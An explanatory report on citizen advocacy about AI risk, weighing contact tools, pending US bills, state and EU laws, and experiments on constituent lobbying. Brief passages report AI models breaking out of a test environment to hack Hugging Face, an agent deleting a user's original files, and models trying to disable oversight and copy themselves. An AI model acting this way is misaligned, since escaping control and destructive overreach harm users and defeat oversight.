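# What ordinary citizens can do to reduce AI risk, and what evidence there is that it works

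## What can a person without expertise do about AI risk?

AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from advanced AI, through deliberate misuse, accidents or a loss of human control. A fairly small number of company executives and public officials make the decisions that raise or lower this risk. Everyone else can only try to influence them by writing to a legislator, signing a petition, marching, cancelling a subscription, objecting to a planning application, voting, or giving money or time. Political scientists have measured the effects of several of these actions on other issues, but the record on AI is short, and campaigners wrote much of it.

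The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the science for policymakers, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on the labour market. Its chapter on malfunctions covers both unreliable systems and loss of control. The definition above treats these as separate risks and leaves out systemic effects.

Deepfake fraud is an everyday example of AI misuse. Criminals generate fake voices or videos to extort or deceive people, and ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* notes that many of the tools cost little or nothing and require no technical skill. Misuse also includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, where a single incident could do far more damage.

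For an accident, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an AI coding agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. While clearing up a test folder, the agent followed shortcuts that pointed back to the originals and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. (The story rests on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared.)

The best-known loss of control happened in July 2026. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. None of these cases was a catastrophe, but they show the kinds of failure that worry people once AI systems are more capable and connected to more things.

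### Who makes the decisions

Company leaders have the most direct control, because they can choose which systems to train, how long to test them and when to release them without needing anyone's vote.

Legislatures can overrule them, but slowly. ControlAI's *How to Help* explains that a bill becomes US federal law only if the House and the Senate both pass it and the President signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. US states also pass their own AI laws, but Congress can block these with a federal rule, which lawyers call preemption.

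Regulators fill in the details of laws and enforce them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require leading AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would let the government halt the release of higher-risk models, according to *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026).

Courts decide who pays when an AI system does damage, and whether a disputed law stands. Most citizens will never bring a court case of this kind, but they can press for laws that make one easier to win. *Possible mistake EAs are making*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that PauseAI UK asked its supporters to write to their MPs for such legislation. PauseAI UK is part of a movement that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development.

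Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines in enormous buildings at known locations, as the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. Local authorities matter because those buildings usually need their permission.

80,000 Hours argues that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few people rank it among their top concerns. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they could have prevented, so they would have more reason to act if the public visibly cared more. On this view, a constituent needs no technical knowledge to show a politician's office what voters care about. The argument about incentives is reasonable, but whether offices behave this way is an empirical question.

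### The actions, and how long they take

Campaign groups publish times for only a few of these actions. ControlAI says its email to a British MP takes less than a minute. 5 Calls, a US non-profit that supplies phone numbers and scripts, advertises five calls in five minutes. A meeting with a congressional office lasts about 30 minutes, but PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* advises requesting one four to six weeks ahead. The other times below are rough estimates and vary a good deal by place and person.

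| Action | What the person does | Time | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form message | Sends a campaign's prewritten text under their own name | 1–5 minutes | A legislator |
| Personal letter | Sets out their own reasons and one request | 30–60 minutes | A legislator |
| Call | Speaks to a staff member or leaves a voicemail | 1–5 minutes per office | A legislator |
| Meeting | Puts the case to staff, in person or online | 30 minutes, plus preparation and a wait of weeks | A legislator |
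| Petition | Adds a name to a shared demand | 1–2 minutes | A government, a parliament or a company |
| Consultation response | Answers questions that officials have published | An hour to several days | A regulator, a ministry or a parliamentary committee |
| Protest | Joins a public demonstration | Half a day with travel | Company leaders or governments, often through the press |
| Boycott | Stops using a product and tells the company why | Minutes to start, months to sustain | Company leaders |
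| Local objection | Writes or speaks about a proposed data centre | An evening or more | A council, planning committee or zoning board |
| Vote | Chooses between candidates partly on AI | Usually under an hour | Future legislators and heads of government |
| Donation | Gives to a candidate or a campaign group | Minutes, plus the money | Legislators, through elections or paid lobbying |
| Regular volunteering | Recruits, organises or canvasses with a group | A few hours a week | Whomever the group is trying to move |

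80,000 Hours also suggests talking candidly to friends and posting on social media. Neither is addressed to decision-makers, so the hope is that worry spreads from person to person until officials notice it.

Volunteers can start their own projects or join existing groups. Boston 25 News reports in *Mass. 'Future Booth' gives residents a direct line to lawmakers* that Ari Rosenthal, a teacher near Boston, set up a phone booth where passers-by can call legislators about a state AI safety bill. By his count, the booth has hosted well over 1,000 conversations. ControlAI runs local "Citizens Chapters" for people who want to do more than send a message.

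### What the contact tools do

The tools an English-speaking newcomer is most likely to find come from four organisations. Three of them send a written message on the user's behalf, and the fourth, 5 Calls, has the user make a phone call.

The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page helps US residents write to Congress. The user enters personal details, and the software identifies their representative and two senators and drafts a message, which the user can edit. One click sends it to all three offices, and the institute forwards any reply to the user's email address.

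The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* tool gives users more choice. It covers state as well as federal officials, so it requires a home address. Users choose which offices to contact and which AI issues to stress, preview a draft based on those choices, edit it if they wish, and send it. The last screen includes an invitation to share the tool.

ControlAI's version depends on the country. In the US, its software writes to the user's senators. In the UK, it generates an email asking the user's MP to sign the group's campaign statement. People in the UK can also enter a postcode through ControlAI's *Mail your MP* and have the group print and post a letter. People elsewhere get a text to copy from ControlAI's *Write to your representative*. It cites a warning about extinction signed by AI company chiefs and Nobel laureates, then asks the official to call publicly for new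 laws against superintelligence. This text is a form message in which senders need to change only the names and the place.

Users of 5 Calls enter a location and choose an issue, and the page shows background, a script and an office phone number. The caller gives a name, city and postcode and makes the request. 5 Calls' *Troubleshooting* explains that the next number appears once the caller marks the result. Callers who reach voicemail should leave a full street address so that staff can count the call. In the general AI script, 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, callers choose one to three requests from a list that includes a ban on superintelligence and oversight of data centres' water use. The scripts are openly partisan, and 5 Calls' *About Us* describes them as taking "a progressive position". ControlAI, which calls itself strictly non-partisan, supplied the content for the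 separate script on the AI Kill Switch Act.

These tools do make contacting a politician less daunting. The forum post about PauseAI UK came from someone who had never contacted an MP, found the idea daunting, and then found the group's email builder "shockingly smooth". But the tools also mean that a message takes little effort to send, and the politician's staff know that. 80,000 Hours encourages people to write but advises against form letters and AI-written ones because neither credibly shows that the sender cares very much.

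### The chain from an action to a lower risk

Every action in the table depends on the same four steps.

1. The action reaches a decision-maker.
2. It changes a decision.
3. The decision becomes a binding rule or a company practice.
4. The rule or practice lowers the risk.

A person without expertise can, for example, email a member of the House of Representatives and ask them to cosponsor H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown.

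Staff open the email, and the member may only ever see a tally. Offices take longer to count written messages than calls, so an email sent just before a vote may not be counted in time, according to an article in the magazine GOOD that favours calling. An email can also go to the wrong person. A senator cannot cosponsor a House bill, so asking one to do so can win general sympathy at most. Rosenthal's booth avoids part of this problem by listing the six legislators most involved in the Massachusetts bill's fate, though a caller may not live in any of their districts.

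Even if the representative hears about the email, it may not affect her decision. She may have opposed the bill from the start and stay opposed, or she may have already planned to cosponsor it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the email made a difference. Campaigners and researchers call this the problem of attribution, and it applies to every action in the table. Often the sender sees no decision. PauseAI warns its volunteers that a staff member will probably say they cannot speak for their boss and will get back to them.

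Most bills stop at the third step. A cosponsor is only one of 435 House members, and cosponsoring does not oblige the leadership to hold a vote. 5 Calls complains that responsibility for AI legislation is spread over half a dozen committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier and AI risks to a "rushing stream" (The Contrarian, *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*). Lieu told an interviewer on 6 August that the bill had to pass "this year" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November, Kyler still listed it among the proposals before Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

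Even a signed law might not make anyone safer. A shutdown order helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and the order reaches every running copy of the system. Kyler, who supports legislation, doubts that such safeguards could work at all, given the evidence that advanced systems can deceive their operators. Campaigners also disagree about which measures would make people safer. ControlAI, for example, does not support moratoriums on data centres because it believes they do nothing about the risk of extinction.

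The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of four chances, each one conditional on the step before:

P(lower risk) = P(reaches) × P(changes a decision) × P(becomes a rule) × P(rule works)

If each of the four steps had an even chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be one in sixteen. Those numbers are illustrative, and surely far too high for a single email. They still show why success at one step is weak evidence of success at the last. For example, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages sent to US officials, but that count doesn't measure how many the offices read or what happened after that.

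A boycott is more direct, since a chief executive can change company practice without a legislature's approval, though they can also reverse the change.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence about these actions differs mainly in how well it shows that the action caused the outcome. Randomised experiments do this best. Researchers randomly choose half of a list of legislators, arrange for constituents to contact them, and compare how the two halves vote. Random selection makes the halves similar in party, district and prior opinion, apart from chance differences that statistics can allow for, so the researchers can attribute a large enough gap in votes to the contact. But a chamber of 100 members is a small sample, so a study that finds no effect distinguishable from zero (a null result) may have been too small to detect one.

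Researchers cannot assign mass protests to towns at random, so some studies use natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the size of protests roughly at random. The standard example is rain, which reduces turnout in some towns but not others for reasons unrelated to local politics. Researchers can then compare what happened afterwards in rainy and dry towns. The inference fails if rain also affected the outcome other than through turnout, so these studies need more assumptions than a randomized experiment does.

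The next strongest evidence comes from documented cases in which someone has tested the rival explanations. ControlAI reported 125 signatures from UK parliamentarians on its statement by May 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the group both briefs parliamentarians itself and provides tools for the public. An investigator would have to ask which of the two persuaded the signatories, and how many would have signed without either. A careful answer can be persuasive, particularly where the dates and documents support it, but it can't be conclusive without a comparison group.

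The weakest evidence is what campaigners and officials report about themselves. ControlAI states that its work "led to" two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. That may be true, but the group has an incentive to believe it. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* draws on surveys of congressional staff, with House chiefs of staff usually the largest group of respondents. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of staff say that a visit or a personalised email would help sway an undecided member. Staff know their offices better than any outsider does, but these surveys measure what staff believe, or like to say, about how members make up their minds.

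The grades rank how firmly a study shows that a cause produced an effect, not how well the finding applies to AI. Even a flawless experiment on an obscure state bill may be a poor guide to a fight over AI law, where some of the richest companies in the world have a stake. A case study of an actual AI law may be more informative, even though it proves less.

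## Which laws are citizens asked to support, and would they reduce the risk?

5 Calls gives callers a script that includes two bills based on different views of the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies keep building more powerful systems as long as they can turn the systems off. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop companies from building the most powerful systems. On its petition page, *Congress*, Food & Water Watch asks only for the ban. Other campaigns ask people to oppose a bill. Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups wrote to congressional leaders against a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

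Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The three most important bills are the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the ban on superintelligence. The full text of the first is public as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office covers the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* outlines the ban in one page, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives a fuller account. The table gives the terms of each bill as introduced.

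| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 / S. 5493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that offer others a system whose training used over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for the biggest spenders | Everyone, for the ban; developers of systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, for the pause |
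| What triggers the duty | Offering such a system; a serious incident outside testing then requires a report within 15 days and allows a shutdown order | Releasing a model, a serious incident, or an official finding of imminent catastrophic risk; large developers also face a yearly audit | Enactment, with the pause lasting until a new federal department has staff and safety rules |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order, with criminal liability if wilful | A "corporate death penalty" for companies and 20 years in prison for individuals |
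| Status | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, while one of its two authors rewrites it | In the House Oversight and Senate Commerce committees |

The rules that already bind AI companies come from a few US states and the European Union.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered companies must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

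New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws make a company's promises legally binding. A developer that ignored its own published safety plan used to risk embarrassment, but under SB 53 the state can sue it. Officials also learn from incident reports about failures they might otherwise never hear of.

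The obvious objection is that developers write their own plans, so a developer can satisfy much of the law by faithfully following a modest one. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Supporters can reply that disclosure is a foundation for stricter rules. There is some evidence for this, since Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the first draft of a federal framework appears to draw on the state laws. But disclosure lowers the risk only if someone who reads the reports has the power and the will to act on them.

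### Independent audits

Illinois' SB 315 requires independent third-party audits. *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The Illinois legislature passed the bill in the spring of 2026, and by July Rep. Lori Trahan's office was listing it among the state statutes on frontier AI safety.

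An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own plan can catch violations, but a company with a bad plan can still pass. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by adding a second check for the largest developers. Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". It would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

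The bill counts precautions as "good enough" if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a good deal of danger. The verifier would also have to weigh the benefits against the deaths the model might cause, when both are speculative.

The developer would also choose and pay its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies worked on similar terms before 2008, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. These safeguards are better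 than none, but a regulator may not discover that a verifier was lax until after an accident.

Audits do have a political advantage. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Shutdown powers

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced one shutdown bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and "AI Off Switch Act" is almost certainly another name for it. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is a separate bill. He introduced it in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

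The case for the shutdown bill rests partly on an export-control directive that the Commerce Department issued in June. The department had concluded that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and its directive led to both models going offline. Lieu argues that the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered only inaction or a worldwide shutdown. His bill would have the Homeland Security Department consider graduated steps such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or restoring an earlier version. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, though the request would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

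The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. A system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer never intended would count, even if no disaster followed. The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws).

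That exclusion may matter a great deal, because the bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model. The government's lawyers could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, and that a model inside another company's servers has left one. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill never defines "other structured testing". The bill would let the department revise every year which companies and systems the law covers, but not what counts as an incident. Congress would do better to settle this before passing the bill, and a constituent could reasonably ask for that.

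Critics object to the bill for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to act fast enough under such a law to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Senator John Kennedy wants companies rather than any government to control the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Bill Gates called a switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring.

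Thierer's worry about a baseline is weaker than it looks, because the bill's minimum is narrow and leaves companies free to compete on many other precautions. Kennedy's proposal would leave the decision to stop with the party that would lose money by stopping. Gates's point is stronger, because the bill does little to speed up detection and gives a company 15 days to report an incident. Its technical standards for shutting a system down would be voluntary, and a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that it has let other people download.

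Connor Leahy of ControlAI endorsed the bill in the statement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office but added that superintelligence would need further measures. The bill would probably reduce the harm from a system that misbehaves visibly and cannot copy itself elsewhere, but it would do much less about a system capable enough to avoid both detection and shutdown.

FOX 13 Seattle also reported that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes. The bill's text creates government fines and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives victims no new right to compensation.

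### A national framework, and what happens to state laws

The FRONTIER Act began as the safety rules in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026. Saxena explains that they split up the draft because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

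This bill is the broadest of the proposals to regulate AI without pausing it. It would require disclosure, audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control. A provisional suspension order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on new evidence.

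Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act would let the government restrict an unreleased model during development or internal use. The two bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a company could use that clause to challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security.

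Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Caleb Knapp of the group Secure AI Now conceded that the bill was imperfect but called it the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far.

A common objection to AI regulation is that it burdens small companies, which can less easily afford lawyers and auditors than large ones. A supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill spares smaller innovators because its duties are tied to very large AI spending. This is largely convincing, since a start-up that trains no model above 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the bill, and even a developer above that line would avoid the audits until its spending reached $1 billion. The Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold has a similar effect, but neither bill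 would cover a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

The bigger fight was over preemption. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, instead barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause may not spare existing laws, because the official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

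Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty different ones and reaches companies in every state. Hendrix reports that two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Demand Progress and its allies say in their letter that states have deliberately kept their few AI laws consistent, so the feared patchwork of state laws does not exist. That fairly describes the frontier safety laws so far, but states could still diverge later.

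Whether preemption would raise or lower the risk depends on the federal law that comes with it. A federal law with licensed verifiers and emergency powers would initially be stronger than SB 53, but if Congress then failed to update it for a decade, states could not fill the gaps.

Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast reports that the version she summarized on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one and override only weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and no new text had appeared by late November. A caller who asks a representative to "support the FRONTIER Act" should therefore say whether they want the federal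 law to allow stronger state laws.

### A pause or a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. The bill would pause advanced AI development. According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that had not already been released.

People who want a pause and people who want regulation disagree mostly about whether anyone could control future AI systems. If regulators can detect and stop a dangerous system, audits and shutdown orders let society keep the benefits of AI while limiting the harm. But if, as Kyler fears, a sufficiently capable system could deceive its operators, the only safe time to stop is before anyone builds it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, endorsing the Kill Switch Act, said that in controlled tests advanced models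 had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. He cited this as a reason to require shutdown mechanisms, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that those mechanisms would always work.

Rep. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, objects that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu also rejects a slowdown, though both men support a kill switch. The sponsors of the ban reply that their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

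That reply has a timing problem, because an American pause would start at once, while an agreement with China might take years or never come. Export controls could slow Chinese developers in the meantime, since they want American chips, but recent policy has loosened those controls. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. But if a superintelligence would be uncontrollable no matter who built it, building it first would be no advantage. How strong the China objection is therefore depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is.

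Defining superintelligence is a harder problem. The sponsors' outline covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current systems already match people on many cognitive tasks, so that wording might have outlawed products now on sale. According to Common Dreams, the definition in the bill they introduced required a system to exceed humans "across most domains", or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. This is narrower but still vague, which is a particular problem in a law that can send people to prison for 20 years. There is no agreed test for "most domains", and a developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it.

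Supporters can rightly answer that the pause does not depend on this definition, because computing power is measurable. The new department that the bill creates could adjust the 10²⁵ threshold each year. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The threshold is also a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and, as The Standard describes it, has no revenue test, so it would affect more and smaller companies. The pause would apparently let established firms keep selling covered models they had already released but stop newcomers from launching one. Read literally, the ban on modifying covered systems might stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

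If it worked as intended, this bill would reduce the risk from superintelligence more than any other here, because it would prevent the hazard instead of managing it. It is also the least likely to become law. Common Dreams quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto would take 290 and 67 if every member voted. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan openings in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

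House Speaker Mike Johnson said in a television interview, reported by Common Dreams, that Congress was less qualified to write rules for AI than the companies developing it. His objection applies to every bill in the table. He is probably right about technical detail, and the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of testing methods to specialists. But how much risk the public should bear is not a technical question, and the companies have a financial interest in the answer.

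### European powers and a proposed treaty

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

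The European Commission's powers are the strongest general powers over frontier models among the laws already in force. A company could escape an order by withdrawing from Europe, but it would lose a very large market. The more realistic worry is that the Commission will hesitate to use its powers against American companies if that could start a trade dispute. The Commission has held these powers for only four months.

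Groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI want an international treaty to halt the most advanced AI development everywhere. Such a treaty would answer the China objection if the main AI powers joined and could check on each other. It has no agreed text yet, so it binds nobody and sets no penalty. Guthrie's doubt about enforcement also applies to it. Today's data centres are large, which would make them easier for inspectors to find, but as AI methods improve, smaller and less conspicuous sites could do the same work.

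### Have the rules in force changed what companies do?

The June export-control directive that took Anthropic's two models offline is the clearest case of a binding order quickly changing what a frontier company does. It doesn't show that the shutdown made anyone safer, or that officials would act as decisively under a new law.

There is much less evidence that SB 53 works. Companies have published safety frameworks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all doing so before California required it, so publication alone doesn't show that the law had any effect. OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but it had good reasons to do so even without the law. The breach happened more than six months after SB 53 took effect, so the law's disclosure rules did not prevent a real loss of control at one of the companies they cover. They might still have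 prevented other incidents or made this one less serious.

A better test would compare how companies covered by each law change their behavior after it takes effect with how similar companies not covered by it change over the same period. Researchers will struggle to find a comparison group because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of them operate in California. New York's law cannot be tested this way yet because its duties have not begun. The three bills in Congress could so far have influenced companies only through the threat that they might pass.

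## Does contacting a legislator change votes?

Campaigners tell people to contact their legislators, and two randomised experiments in American state legislatures support that advice. Contact from constituents made legislators more likely to vote for a bill, by an estimated 20 percentage points in one experiment and 12 in the other. These are large effects for a few emails or calls. The true effects are probably smaller, and both bills attracted much less attention than AI does now.

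### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first experiment in New Hampshire, where a coalition was campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. Constituents emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, and Bergan compared that group's votes with those of the other legislators. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, which would mean they won over about one in five of the legislators who received them.

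*Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the average at only three emails per legislator. That may still be more than most New Hampshire legislators usually get on one bill, since each represents only about 3,000 people. According to the review, most of the emails were probably form messages, though the original paper doesn't specify.

The review describes the result as statistically significant, which usually means that the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) excludes zero. But an interval centred on 20 could still run from just above zero to almost 40, so the experiment is decent evidence that the emails helped but poor evidence of how much.

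Bergan suggested in his original paper that phone calls might work better than emails, because personal contact works better in voter turnout drives (conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). He and his colleague Rick Cole tested calls in 2011, during a campaign for a Michigan bill to require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, grouped the state's legislators by party, chamber, district and past position on bullying bills, among other things, then drew lots within each group to choose whom to target. This made it unlikely that the target list would, by chance, be filled with legislators who already liked the bill. A consulting firm then phoned people in the targeted districts, told them about a student who had killed himself after an assault by older pupils, and asked if they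 would urge their legislator to vote for the bill. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

Legislators on the target list were about 12 points more likely to support the bill on final passage. *Writing Your Representatives* reports this result as significant too, so by the same reasoning the interval could run from just above zero to about 24 points. The calls did no better than the New Hampshire emails, but the estimates are too imprecise, and the bills too different, to tell whether calls or emails work better.

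The researchers set targets of 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator. In an article for the London School of Economics, Bergan reports that being contacted had an effect, but more calls did not increase it. He suggests that state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues, so a handful of calls may be enough.

That is plausible, but another possibility is that chance produced part of the effect. When a treatment works, more of it often works better, so the lack of that pattern here is a mild reason to suspect chance. The 65-call group showed a slightly weaker effect than the other two, though the difference was not significant. Michigan has 148 legislators, so four equal groups would have had only 37 members each, and a simple comparison between two groups that small could miss a difference of 20 points.

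Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls worked better on some legislators than on others, using ten characteristics such as gender, seniority and the closeness of the last election. Only party seemed to matter, and that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

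Less direct messages may not have the same effect. New Hampshire residents can register an opinion online before a public hearing, and many advocacy groups encourage them to. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* concludes that this may have little impact on how representatives vote. Citizens Count staff had heard legislators say that their colleagues disregard online submissions. One representative proposed a law requiring committees to report how public comments had influenced them, but the House rejected it. This evidence is observational, so it is weaker than Bergan's experiment in the same state, but it is a reason not to assume that legislators notice every online submission.

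### Why would a few calls matter?

The usual explanation is that legislators often do not know what their constituents think. If so, a call gives them information they can use.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether legislators vote differently when they know what their constituents think, without having constituents call them. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

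This experiment is better evidence for the explanation than for the claim that calling works. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators the results of a large survey. A caller gives them one opinion, and a campaign's callers already agree with the campaign. Information about a district's opinion can also move a legislator either way, so it helps a campaign only if local opinion is more favourable than the legislator had thought.

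Several other studies found that American politicians and congressional staff overestimate how conservative voters are. Newer research by Alex Furnas, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, found less evidence of this general bias but did find that people project their own opinions onto the public. A legislator who is relaxed about AI risks would therefore tend to assume that voters are relaxed too. Calls from worried constituents could correct that impression.

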